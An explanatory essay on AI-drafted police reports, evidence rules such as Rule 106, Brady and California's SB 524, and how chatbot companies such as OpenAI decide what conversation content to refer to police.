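Relying on the officer's signature assumes that the officer still has an independent memory to check the draft against. Stanley's white paper disputes that, because later information can change what people remember about an event. An officer and a camera each catch things the other misses, so together they provide two pieces of evidence. But if the officer first reads a draft made from the camera's audio, details that only the officer noticed may fade or never come to mind. The signed report then looks like separate evidence when it is a summary of the recording.

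Suppose the officer who stopped the man with the jacket handles five more calls before doing the paperwork. According to the draft, the man said nothing. This fits the officer's memory of a silent, nervous man, and the receipt was a two-second detail. Because the draft helped to form his recollection, the officer can sign in good faith that the report matches it.

A draft can also give an officer information he didn't have at the time. An officer may search someone without legal grounds, and the microphone may have picked up a background remark that would have justified the search. If the draft includes the remark, Stanley argues, the officer can adopt it as his reason afterwards. The white paper also cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who thinks that having to write down a reason for each stop or search reminds officers of the limits on their power. Approving a reason written by software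 may not have the same effect.

The evidence for the memory argument is mostly indirect. Stanley cites no experiment in which officers read AI drafts and then forgot things. On the RTI podcast, Quinn referred to early research suggesting that people remember less of a text when a language model writes it for them. Adams, a former police officer, thought it obvious that officers remember reports they wrote better than reports they only read. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is on working officers who review AI drafts.

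Boivin and Gendron found that people who relied on memory alone made more mistakes. This is compatible with the ACLU's proposal that officers give their own account first and look at the recording afterwards, because the footage can still correct their mistakes. The finding conflicts only with a policy of never using the footage.

### Errors that a quick reading catches, and others

In December 2025, police in Heber City were testing two AI report-writing tools, Draft One and Code Four, when a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) attributes the error to Draft One. The error became a joke around the world in January 2026. Keel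 said it had taught the department how important it is to correct AI drafts, and the department continued to use them.

Supporters can fairly call this a success for sign-off because a human read the draft and caught the mistake, though nobody could have missed it. SmarterArticles compares the frog with a draft in which a suspect reaches *into* his waistband when he actually reached *toward* it. That draft describes a man going for a gun, and a tired officer could easily miss the error. Background sound can also produce believable mistakes. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have attributed a threat to the man on the sofa.

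The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, found an otherwise excellent AI-drafted report that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor there, wrote that an officer could easily miss such an error, given how much material officers have to review on deadline.

In a November 2025 ruling on immigration agents' use of force in the Chicago area, Judge Sara Ellis described a more worrying use of AI. Body-camera video showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asking it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. A model given so little information must either leave out most of what happened or invent it. Ellis wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate. ChatGPT is a general chatbot without the controls that Axon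 has built into Draft One, so the case is weak evidence about that product. It does show that a signature's value as a safeguard depends on who signs. An agent who has used force has an interest in how the report reads, and may be reluctant to add facts that favour the other side.

The surviving footage served as a check on the report here, as supporters of sign-off would expect, but it did so because people suing the government had brought the matter before a judge. Stanley notes in the white paper that lawyers and judges in minor criminal cases often have only the police report and the defendant's word. The video of the man and his receipt may sit unwatched on a server for years. To address this, Boulder has staff compare reports with the footage in monthly audits. If the auditors choose reports at random and watch the whole recording, they should find omissions that the signing officers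 missed.

### Drafts that disappear and safeguards that departments turn off

A department could learn how well sign-off works by comparing each AI draft with the version the officer signed. The comparison would show whether officers regularly add what the microphone missed or sign report after report without changing anything.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reviewed user manuals, emails and records from police departments and found that Draft One made it impossible to compare the AI's draft with the signed report. The officer copied the finished text into the department's own system, and closing the window deleted the draft. The log showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. If a report called a gesture "threatening", nobody could tell afterwards whether the officer had chosen the word or the model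 had inferred it from the audio.

Many departments couldn't identify which reports had started as AI drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could list them because it required each one to include a line disclosing the use of AI. A search for that line found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

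An Axon product manager told a panel that the company erased drafts "by design", because the last thing it wanted was to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report. EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike one an officer writes alone, has two authors, and a court may need to know which of them wrote a sentence. EFF asked Axon to clarify some points but had received no reply when it published.

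EFF has the stronger argument, although erasing a draft leaves the evidence about the suspect intact, because the recording still exists and a defence lawyer can find the receipt on it. Erasing the draft harms anyone who wants to know whether officers' corrections work, and any officer who needs to show that a false statement came from the software. California has since required police by law to keep first drafts, and Axon has introduced reports that count the drafts each officer generates and submits. These counts show departments who uses the tool, but not whether anyone improved a draft before signing it.

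Axon did build features to make officers read carefully. One inserts an absurd sentence at random, such as one about a flying squirrel, to catch officers who sign without reading. Axon's chief executive admitted that most departments said they wouldn't use it. Another setting, on by default, stopped Draft One from drafting reports on felonies and arrests. By November 2024, when the ACLU published its white paper, Axon executives were saying that most departments using the product had turned this setting off and drafted reports on all incidents. EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the checks against submitting unread drafts at least three times.

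Planting an absurd detail in the draft, such as a squirrel, would test only whether officers read what is on the page. A better test for omissions would remove something the officer is known to have seen and record whether the officer puts it back. None of the safeguards Axon has described works this way.

### Prosecutors take different sides

Clark told local police chiefs in a September 2024 memo that King County prosecutors would accept no report narrative that AI had helped to produce. Theirs was the first prosecutor's office in the country to announce such a refusal publicly, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). The memo, which GeekWire published in full, is largely about protecting officers, who sign their reports under penalty of perjury. Clark imagined an officer who insists in court that a report is accurate, then blames the AI when the defence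 proves it wrong, but has no draft left to show that the AI made the error. Prosecutors might then have to tell the defence about the false report whenever that officer testified in a new case.

Axon replied that it had adjusted its model to minimise speculation and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. Clark was already criticising that review policy, because he thought officers would miss things. The two sides largely agree about the danger. According to Fortune (2024), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told reporters that prosecutors never want an officer on the stand who says "The AI wrote that, I didn't".

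Prosecutors elsewhere have been more welcoming. Redfearn said district attorneys liked the quality of Boulder's reports so much that his department extended Draft One from minor incidents to everything, including a sexual assault case. In Oklahoma City, half the prosecutors police consulted liked the tool. The rest first wanted to see how defence lawyers would attack it, so the department kept it for minor incidents without arrests.

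Doubts have persisted as the tools have improved. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, reported that the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution in September 2026. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, emailed police agencies in November about disclosing AI use in written narratives.

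Police are adopting the tools anyway. In July 2026, San Diego's department asked vendors for information about software that writes reports with AI, though it had barred officers from using AI to write reports earlier that year. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reported an estimated contract value of between $500,000 and $3 million. On 2 December 2026, a post by The Independent, which readers shared as *AI Police Reports Are a Growing Concern*, described such reports as a growing concern "as use by departments expands".

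A department could use AI to help write reports and still preserve the officer's memory by having the officer give an account first. The ACLU's white paper suggests that officers record a spoken account of the incident in their own words, which software would then transcribe and tidy up. The department would keep the audio. Adams favours a similar process, in which the officer starts with notes or dictation, the model turns them into a draft, and the officer reviews it sentence by sentence. Draft One can already do much of this, since Axon says that an officer's typed or spoken notes can replace the transcript.

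Officers who work this way will save less time, and some will still forget the receipt or prefer not to mention it. But the officer's account will be separate from the camera's, so a supervisor or defence lawyer could compare the two.

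## The legal view that the other side may complete a partial record

A defence lawyer who finds the receipt on the officer's recording still has to show it to a judge or jury. Courts faced this problem long before AI, and they generally let each side quote whatever helps it, as long as the other side can put back what the listener needs to understand the quotation.

People who favour a right to complete the record would extend it to AI reports. They would rely on the observed party to correct the selection, rather than expect a company, a police officer or a language model to select fairly. Nobody has a better reason to search the record, and he was usually there and remembers what is missing. But first he has to learn of the report, get the full record and reach somebody who can order the missing part added. American law has separate rules for these steps, and some are much weaker than others.

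### How the rule of completeness works

In an American trial, the two sides normally present their evidence in turn. The rule of completeness is an exception that lets a party add the omitted parts of a statement when fairness requires it. Courts have applied some form of the rule since at least the seventeenth century, according to Capra and Richter (2020) in *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*. The federal version, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, dates from 1975.

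The rule's drafters reasoned that words taken out of context mislead people and that a correction later in the trial may not undo the damage. For example, jurors who hear half a confession may have made up their minds by the time the defence can present the rest, days later.

When a party introduces all or part of a statement, the U.S. Code's *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Statements* lets the opponent require the immediate addition of any other part, or a separate statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered" together with the first. The motive for the cut is irrelevant, so a prosecutor who in good faith passes on a misleading excerpt that software chose has to accept the correction, just like one who cut the statement on purpose. The rule therefore suits AI reports, where often nobody meant to mislead.

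Under the fairness test, as Capra and Richter explain, federal courts order completion only when the first part gives a distorted idea of what the person said and the rest would correct it. In a 2019 case, prosecutors introduced a man's admission that he owned a gun but left out his earlier denial. An appeals court saw no need to add the denial, because the admission meant the same thing without it. Temple Law School's *Rule 106* mentions a defendant who wanted the jury to hear more of his police interview, partly to "humanize" him, but the judges refused.

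The rule restores only some exculpatory context. The novelist's third message would probably pass this test, because it shows that the line about the garage is a narrator's words rather than a threat. If he had also told the chatbot that he had never hit anyone, that message might count in his favour, but a judge could leave it out because it wouldn't change what the line means.

A prosecutor might also object that the third message came an hour before the line. Capra and Richter cite a 2018 case in which judges refused to add testimony partly because it came many pages before the quoted passage. But that testimony also dealt with unrelated questions, whereas the novelist spent the whole hour on one book.

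### The man who had sold the gun

Capra and Richter illustrate the rule with a murder trial. A police witness testifies that the defendant confessed to buying the gun used in the murder. The witness doesn't mention that, in the same confession, the defendant said he had sold it months before the murder. Although the witness has said nothing false, any sensible juror will wrongly conclude that the defendant admitted owning the gun at the time of the killing.

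Until December 2023, prosecutors could raise two objections to keep the sale from the jury. The first was the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true. An exemption lets prosecutors use a defendant's own words against him but doesn't let him use them in his defence, so the jury could hear about the purchase but not the sale. The second was that Rule 106 covered only written and recorded statements, and this confession was spoken.

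Many federal courts found ways around these objections, but some didn't. Temple Law School quotes a 2018 appeals ruling that the rule of completeness "cannot trump the hearsay rules". It gives the hypothetical example of a signed confession in which a man says "I stabbed her", then explains that she charged at him with a lead pipe and ran into the knife he was holding. In a court that took the strict view, the prosecutor could read out the first part and keep the jury from hearing the second.

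The 2023 amendment removed both obstacles. Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the rules committee's explanation that a party who creates a false impression shouldn't be able to protect it with a hearsay objection. When the missing part helps only if it is true, as with the sale of the gun, the jury may now treat it as proof of the fact, though jurors may still decide that the man is lying.

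Rule 106 now covers spoken statements and statements made through conduct, which could help the man with the jacket. When an officer asks whether he has paid and he holds out a receipt, he is answering yes, so a court could treat the gesture as a statement.

Somebody still has to prove that an unrecorded statement was made. The committee expects judges to refuse completion if there is no admissible evidence of the statement, and they can also refuse if proving it would be too difficult relative to its value as evidence. If the camera missed the receipt and the officer has forgotten it, the man may have to testify and face cross-examination. Temple Law School points out that a defendant who can correct the record only by testifying is under pressure to give up the right to remain silent.

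The amendment binds only federal courts, but most police reports end up in state courts. Pennsylvania's version, *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (Pennsylvania Courts, 2025), still applies only to written or recorded statements and does not address hearsay. In a consultation on the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* that closed in March 2024, Utah proposed copying the federal change.

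### A redacted phone call in Alaska

In *Steven v. State*, Alaska prosecutors accused Charlie Steven of having sex in October 2016 with a woman, M.F., who he knew was incapacitated by alcohol. The day after the alleged offence, a state trooper with a warrant secretly recorded a phone call between them. M.F. said Steven knew she wouldn't have approved if she had been sober, and he agreed. He also told her that he had asked five times whether she was sure, and that she "kept saying ya".

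The jury heard Steven agree that she wouldn't have approved and ask for forgiveness. Prosecutors had cut his claim that he had asked her and she had said yes, calling those lines "self-serving" hearsay. His lawyer asked the judge to admit the whole call. The judge adjusted some of the edits to avoid misleading the jury, but kept out the lines about consent. Steven chose not to testify, and the jury convicted him.

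Alaska's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in *Charlie Willie Steven v. State of Alaska* (opinion by Wollenberg, 2023). The main questions at trial were whether M.F. was incapacitated and whether Steven knew it, and the missing lines were relevant to both. Without them, his request for forgiveness sounded like a confession. The jury should have been able to weigh the lines, even though they don't prove him innocent. A person can say yes while too drunk to understand what is happening, and M.F. told him on the call that she had been very drunk.

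Alaska's courts had suggested that their version of Rule 106 let a party bring forward only evidence that was already admissible. Wollenberg rejected that reading. Alaska's courts, too, can now admit an otherwise inadmissible part of a recorded statement when the jury needs it to understand another part.

Supporters of a right to complete can point to this case as a success, but it also shows how much the right depends on access to the full record. Both sides had the full transcript and argued over the exact lines, so nobody had to discover the omission. The trial judge still got it wrong, and the correction came seven years after the call. The transcript was also missing from the file that the trial court sent to the appeals court, apparently by mistake, but Steven's lawyer had attached a copy to the appeal. If the police had kept only an AI summary of the call, the lawyer might have had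 no transcript to attach.

### Summaries of records too long for court

Rule 106 was written with quotations in mind. The closest federal rule for summaries is Rule 1006, which lets a party summarise writings, recordings or photographs too voluminous for a court to examine conveniently. The party must let the other side examine or copy the originals at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order the originals brought to court.

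An amendment that took effect in December 2024 makes clear that such a summary is evidence in its own right, even if nobody introduces the originals. The committee's notes, which Capra and colleagues reprint, accept that jurors will usually see nothing else from the documents. A judge can still exclude a summary that is argumentative or inaccurate if the risk of unfairness substantially outweighs its value. (An AI-made timeline that a lawyer shows only to help jurors follow the evidence comes under Rule 107 instead. It isn't evidence, and it normally stays out of the jury room.)

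If prosecutors summarise two years of the novelist's chats, his lawyer can demand all of them, which is far more than a reader of the original one-line report had. But somebody then has to read them, because checking the summary line by line won't reveal what it leaves out. The novelist remembers explaining his book, so he can tell his lawyer where to look. A defendant who has forgotten an offhand remark from eighteen months ago can't do that, so his lawyer has to search all the chats.

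### Whether an AI paraphrase counts as a statement

If a company's software writes "The user described a plan to attack a man in his garage", the words are the software's, not the novelist's. Rule 106 applies to statements, and the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. A prosecutor could therefore argue that an AI paraphrase isn't a statement and leaves nothing to complete. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules takes a similar view of hearsay in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). It considers the hearsay rule unlikely to apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

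The better argument is that when a prosecutor offers an AI paraphrase to prove what the novelist wrote, the novelist should be able to add his own words, because the prosecutor is using the novelist's statement against him. The police witness in the gun example is also paraphrasing, and so are most people who repeat a conversation in court. Before the federal rules existed, courts accepted a witness's account of the substance of a conversation and let the other side complete it. Capra and Richter describe a 1960 California case in which an officer repeated a driver's admission that he had gone through a red light. The court let the defence bring out the rest of what the driver had told the officer, that his brakes had failed. The committee's notes on the 2023 amendment don't discuss AI, however, and a judge could disagree.

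Reports of what somebody did are harder to fit under the rule of completeness, because the acts they describe usually aren't statements. John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped American evidence law, left acts out of the doctrine because he thought that one act seldom misleads without the others, whereas words taken alone easily do. But a clip of a man dragging a woman backwards by the arm does mislead if it starts ten seconds too late to show the approaching bus. Film of the bus isn't hearsay, so the defence can still show it later in the trial and loses only the right to interrupt the other side's evidence with it. California's rule of completeness, unlike the federal one, covers acts as well as words.

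A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, addresses AI evidence directly but concerns reliability more than completeness. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule might well cover a program's estimate that a message is 90% likely to be a real threat, but it probably wouldn't cover a plain summary of a conversation, because summarising one takes no special expertise.

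The latest draft would at least prompt some useful questions. It would require notice to the other side before trial and, normally, an expert to explain how the system works. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If courts asked these questions about AI summaries too, companies would have a reason to keep the full record.

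That draft could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The first version was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no existing problem that needed a rule, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to recommend it yet, and in June its parent committee sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*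 describes officials as now "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

### What prosecutors have to disclose

A right to add the missing part of a record is of little use to a defendant who doesn't know that anything is missing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and matters to guilt or punishment. John Brady had admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said that his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors let Brady's lawyer see several of the companion's statements but withheld the one in which the companion admitted the killing.

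*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended the prosecution's duty of disclosure to favourable evidence that the police know about but the prosecutor doesn't. Judges must also consider the combined effect of everything withheld. This matters for AI reports because several small omissions may together change how a reader understands what happened. The defendant must show that the missing evidence undermines confidence in the verdict, but doesn't have to prove that he would have been acquitted.

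*Brady* applies even when prosecutors fail to disclose evidence in good faith, so it suits AI omissions better than most of the other rules. If the software leaves out the receipt and the officer doesn't notice, the police still have the recording that shows it. A court would probably expect prosecutors to hand over that recording even if nobody had watched it.

Prosecutors may only have to hand over the full record. When the government prosecuted Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, it gave his lawyers access to several hundred million pages. He argued that this buried the favourable evidence, but a federal appeals court found in 2009 that the government hadn't violated *Brady*. A defence lawyer with a small budget might make the same argument about 200 hours of video.

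The duty also covers only what the government's side has. If OpenAI sends the police only one line, the novelist's third message stays on the company's servers, and the prosecutor does not have it to disclose. The novelist can look for it in his own account, but if the company has closed the account, he may have to ask the company or a court for a copy.

England and Wales put more of the burden on the police. A code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. An English detective who received only the line about the garage would have to consider asking for the rest of the conversation and shouldn't wait for the novelist to suggest it. US constitutional law imposes no such general duty.

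The English duty to look for exculpatory context can fail too, especially when records are large, because somebody still has to recognise that context. In December 2017, the rape trial of Liam Allan, a student in London, collapsed after prosecutors gave his lawyers more than 40,000 messages from the complainant's phone. Some of them cast serious doubt on the allegations. The police had had the messages all along but hadn't disclosed them, and Allan had spent nearly two years under suspicion.

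### When the full record no longer exists

Larry Youngblood went to prison in Arizona for sexually assaulting a boy. The police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothes, so experts couldn't get useful results from the stains on them. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence doesn't violate a defendant's constitutional rights unless the police acted in bad faith, which Youngblood couldn't show. In 2000, newer DNA tests on the remaining evidence proved he was innocent.

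An AI summary can make bad faith even harder to prove. Suppose the police routinely delete recordings of minor incidents after a few months. An officer checks the signed report on the man with the jacket, sees nothing in it that might help the man and lets the deletion go ahead. The officer has acted honestly, because the report left out the receipt and so gave no reason to keep the video. If a private company deletes its own records, *Youngblood* normally doesn't apply.

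State legislatures can set stricter rules, and California has done so for part of the record with *SB 524*. The California Public Defenders Association was behind the bill, according to the bill analysis. The association's executive director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

The law is now California *Penal Code section 13663*. An official police report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the software and which recordings the software used. This ends the practice of erasing drafts, at least in California.

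A defence lawyer who has the draft and the log can see what the officer changed and which footage to request, but the section doesn't itself require the agency to keep that footage. If the draft and the signed report both omit the receipt, comparing them won't reveal it, and the log may refer to a video that no longer exists. A rule requiring the agency to keep the recording for as long as it keeps the report would help the man with the jacket more.

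The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This seems sensible, because otherwise a lawyer could present every correction as a change of story, and officers would have a reason to leave drafts uncorrected. But the law covers only software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply to an officer who types a few notes into a general chatbot. It also does not apply to a referral that a company writes itself.

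Utah's law is less strict. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. Reports that contain AI-written text must carry a disclaimer, and their authors must certify that they have checked them for accuracy. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the first draft. A later Utah bill also deals with settings that an agency doesn't use or lets employees switch off, a weakness also found in Draft One. A disclaimer may prompt a defence lawyer to ask for the recording, but it doesn't show what the report omits.

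### Omissions in warrant applications

When police need a warrant to search a house or arrest somebody, they apply to a judge with a sworn statement, and the person it concerns isn't there to correct it. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge the statement afterwards if it contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood. Lower courts have extended this to omissions. The judge adds the missing facts to the application and asks whether it would still have justified the warrant, much as Lee and colleagues put omitted facts back into their summaries to see whether the decision changed.

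The novelist would probably satisfy that part of the test. A judge might allow a search after reading "He wrote that he would wait in a man's garage and finish it", but probably not after reading "While drafting a crime novel with a chatbot, he wrote a line in which the narrator waits in a man's garage", unless the police had other evidence.

He would probably lose anyway, because he also has to show that the officer left out the novel deliberately or recklessly. Carelessness or an honest mistake isn't enough, and an officer who received one line from a company didn't know about the novel. Under *Franks*, the officer's honesty matters, not a private informant's, so he couldn't rely on the company's choice of what to send either.

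A suspect's lawyer could argue that an officer was reckless to swear to a single line from a long conversation without asking for the rest. This argument should become stronger as officers learn how AI excerpts lose context, but courts often treat a failure to investigate further as mere carelessness. Even if the suspect won, the court would usually only exclude what the police had found, long after they had searched his house.

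### Cases that never reach a trial

In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions result from guilty pleas. Rule 106 doesn't help defendants who plead guilty, because no prosecutor introduces the misleading excerpt at a trial. The man with the jacket might meet his lawyer for ten minutes, read a report in which he failed to answer a simple question, and accept a small fine so that he can go home, without either of them having seen the video.

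The duty to disclose is also weaker before a plea. The Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors don't have to reveal evidence that would only damage a witness's credibility. Lower courts disagree about whether prosecutors must reveal evidence of innocence at that stage.

The federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, don't apply when a judge issues a warrant or considers bail, or when a grand jury decides whether to charge someone. A police officer can decide to knock on a door without a judge's approval. Employers' disciplinary hearings don't follow the rules of evidence either, so a worker who wants to complete the record depends on company policy, a union agreement or a legal right of access to the data.

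Supporters can reply that the prospect of a trial influences these earlier decisions. A prosecutor who expects the defence to play the whole call has a reason to listen to it before filing charges, and a company that expects a subpoena has a reason to keep its logs. This probably helps in serious cases with capable defence lawyers. It helps much less for someone facing a small fine or someone the police question and release without charge.

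The drafters of Rule 106 thought that even a few days could be too long to leave a misleading quotation uncorrected during a trial. Police who receive the line about the garage may go to the novelist's home the same evening, and a judge might not hear about his book for months.

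## How much of a chatbot conversation should reach the police

When a chatbot company reports a user to the police, it decides how much of the conversation to send. It can send a single alarming line, all the user's messages, or the whole exchange including the chatbot's replies. A judge may later let somebody complete a misleading record, but by then the police have usually acted on what they first received.

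Supporters and critics of minimal disclosure agree that a chatbot company should contact the police when somebody's life is in danger, but they disagree about how many of the messages around the dangerous one it should send. Supporters want the company to send as little as the emergency allows, because the conversation is private and the user is probably harmless. Critics answer that an excerpt is easy to misread, and that a harmless user has the most to lose from a misreading.

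### The case for sending as little as possible

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found chatbot logs in 12 court cases from the previous two years. In one, lawyers defending social media companies added to the public record the questions a teenager had asked ChatGPT about his father. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the reporters that a chat log contains "the whole prompt and the background you provided", so nobody has to guess what the user was thinking.

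That makes a complete conversation very useful to the police and potentially harmful to the person who wrote it. The novelist's conversation contains little except a chapter of a thriller, but someone else's might mention a drug habit or a sister who has overstayed her visa, and an officer investigating a threat could act on those too. If most flagged users are harmless, as in the invented figures for the novelist's case, most of the people who lose their privacy this way will also be harmless.

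The law does little to protect a chat once it has left the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. In February 2026, however, a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim from a financial executive who had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about defence strategies. Claude isn't a lawyer, and the man's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it.

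Therapists in California have worked under something like minimal disclosure for fifty years. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who spoke to the student, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her about two months later. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, but should also protect the patient's privacy as far as the danger allows. The comparison is limited because a therapist has met the patient and can answer an officer's questions, while a company's reviewer knows the user only from the text.

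American privacy law also favours restraint. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily giving their contents to the government. An exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury covers only communications "relating to the emergency". Congress wrote the act with email and remote storage in mind, so a court might decide that it doesn't cover chatbots. Anthropic similarly gives user data to the authorities generally only when legal process requires it, with an exception for imminent physical harm, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

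In some US courts, police take a legal risk if they read parts of a chatbot conversation that the company's own staff never read. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments that its software matched to known images of child abuse, though no Google employee had opened them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution required one, because the officer had seen more than anyone at Google had. Other federal courts have been more permissive.

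The police can still ask a judge for a warrant to see the rest of the conversation, and the judge can weigh the user's privacy against the police's reasons for wanting it. Supporters therefore see the short first report as the start of an inquiry, with the full conversation to follow if the report seems worth pursuing.

### A short report can still include the context

Critics doubt that the full conversation will follow the excerpt. Officers who believe someone will die on Friday won't wait for a warrant before they knock on the door, and they can't tell from a single line that an explanation exists.

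OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency requests. In the following three months, OpenAI made over 200 referrals on its own initiative. At that rate, it would have made about 400 between January and June, and police could have followed up at most about a third of them with a request for content. This is only suggestive, because the periods differ and referrals may have risen sharply over the year. Police also may not always have needed to make a request, since some referrals may already have contained the whole conversation, and Price says that most people let police search their phones when asked.

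The two sides disagree less if they focus on which messages the company sends rather than how much it sends. In the novelist's case, the choice of message misleads the police. Suppose the company had sent the line about the garage, the third message, and a sentence explaining that the user had spent an hour drafting a crime novel. The police would have understood the line and learned almost nothing more about his private life. The emergency exception would probably allow this, since a message that bears on whether there is an emergency surely relates to it.

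The data minimisation principle in European data-protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, but also requires that the data be "adequate" for it. One line from a novel, for example, isn't adequate for deciding whether to arrest its author.

Some context won't fit into a few messages. A user may have made the same bleak joke about her boss every Monday for two years, and an officer would need to know this to see that the latest one isn't a threat. The company then has to either send a great deal of private material or describe the pattern in a summary, which might omit something important. Which is worse depends on how good the company's reviewers are, so a privacy rule can't settle it.

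### How OpenAI decides whom to report

When an OpenAI reviewer refers a flagged case for deeper investigation, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most cases are not reported to the police and lead to a ban at most.

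OpenAI's published account explains when the company makes a referral but sets no rule for how much of the conversation to send. It is more specific about parents. When OpenAI detects signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, it may notify the parents, but it gives them only the information they need to support the teenager's safety and no access to the conversation. This limit makes sense for parents, who can ask the teenager directly, but an armed police officer who does not know the user needs more information.

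Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company may give users its reasons for an enforcement decision and may reconsider it based on what they add. The novelist could appeal, explain his book and get his account back, but this wouldn't help him with the police, because an appeal changes what OpenAI does with the account and an officer would already have the referral. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses handles this better, because a company that discloses personal information because of an emergency must promptly tell the person in writing. The novelist would then at least know that there is something to correct.

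Review also takes time, and OpenAI may have too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A reviewer with a long queue will find it quicker to judge the flagged message alone than to read the conversation from the start.

OpenAI published its referral figure on 30 October 2026, in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the post doesn't break the number down by outcome or place. Rijo also notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI linked to two news stories about referrals that had made a difference, but successes picked by the company can't show how often it is wrong. To judge that, readers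 would need to know how many referrals led the police to somebody dangerous, how many led them to somebody like the novelist, and how many the police ignored. OpenAI plans to publish its first full safety report, with anonymised examples, in early 2027.

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is at most about one per million users. It reports suspected child sexual abuse about 300 times as often, and sent 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house for them in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it, but no general federal law requires them to report threats, so OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for reporting violence.

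### Tumbler Ridge and other missed warnings

The threshold for telling the police has moved. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the account of a user in British Columbia, and a human reviewer considered whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't refer the user to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Altman later apologised that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

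About two weeks after the shooting, an OpenAI vice-president, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the company's new criteria in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. The criteria allow that a user may be dangerous even if he never mentions a target, a method or a time. Under them, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago", so at least part of it came before the shooting, although people often describe it as a response. After the shooting, OpenAI promised further changes, including direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

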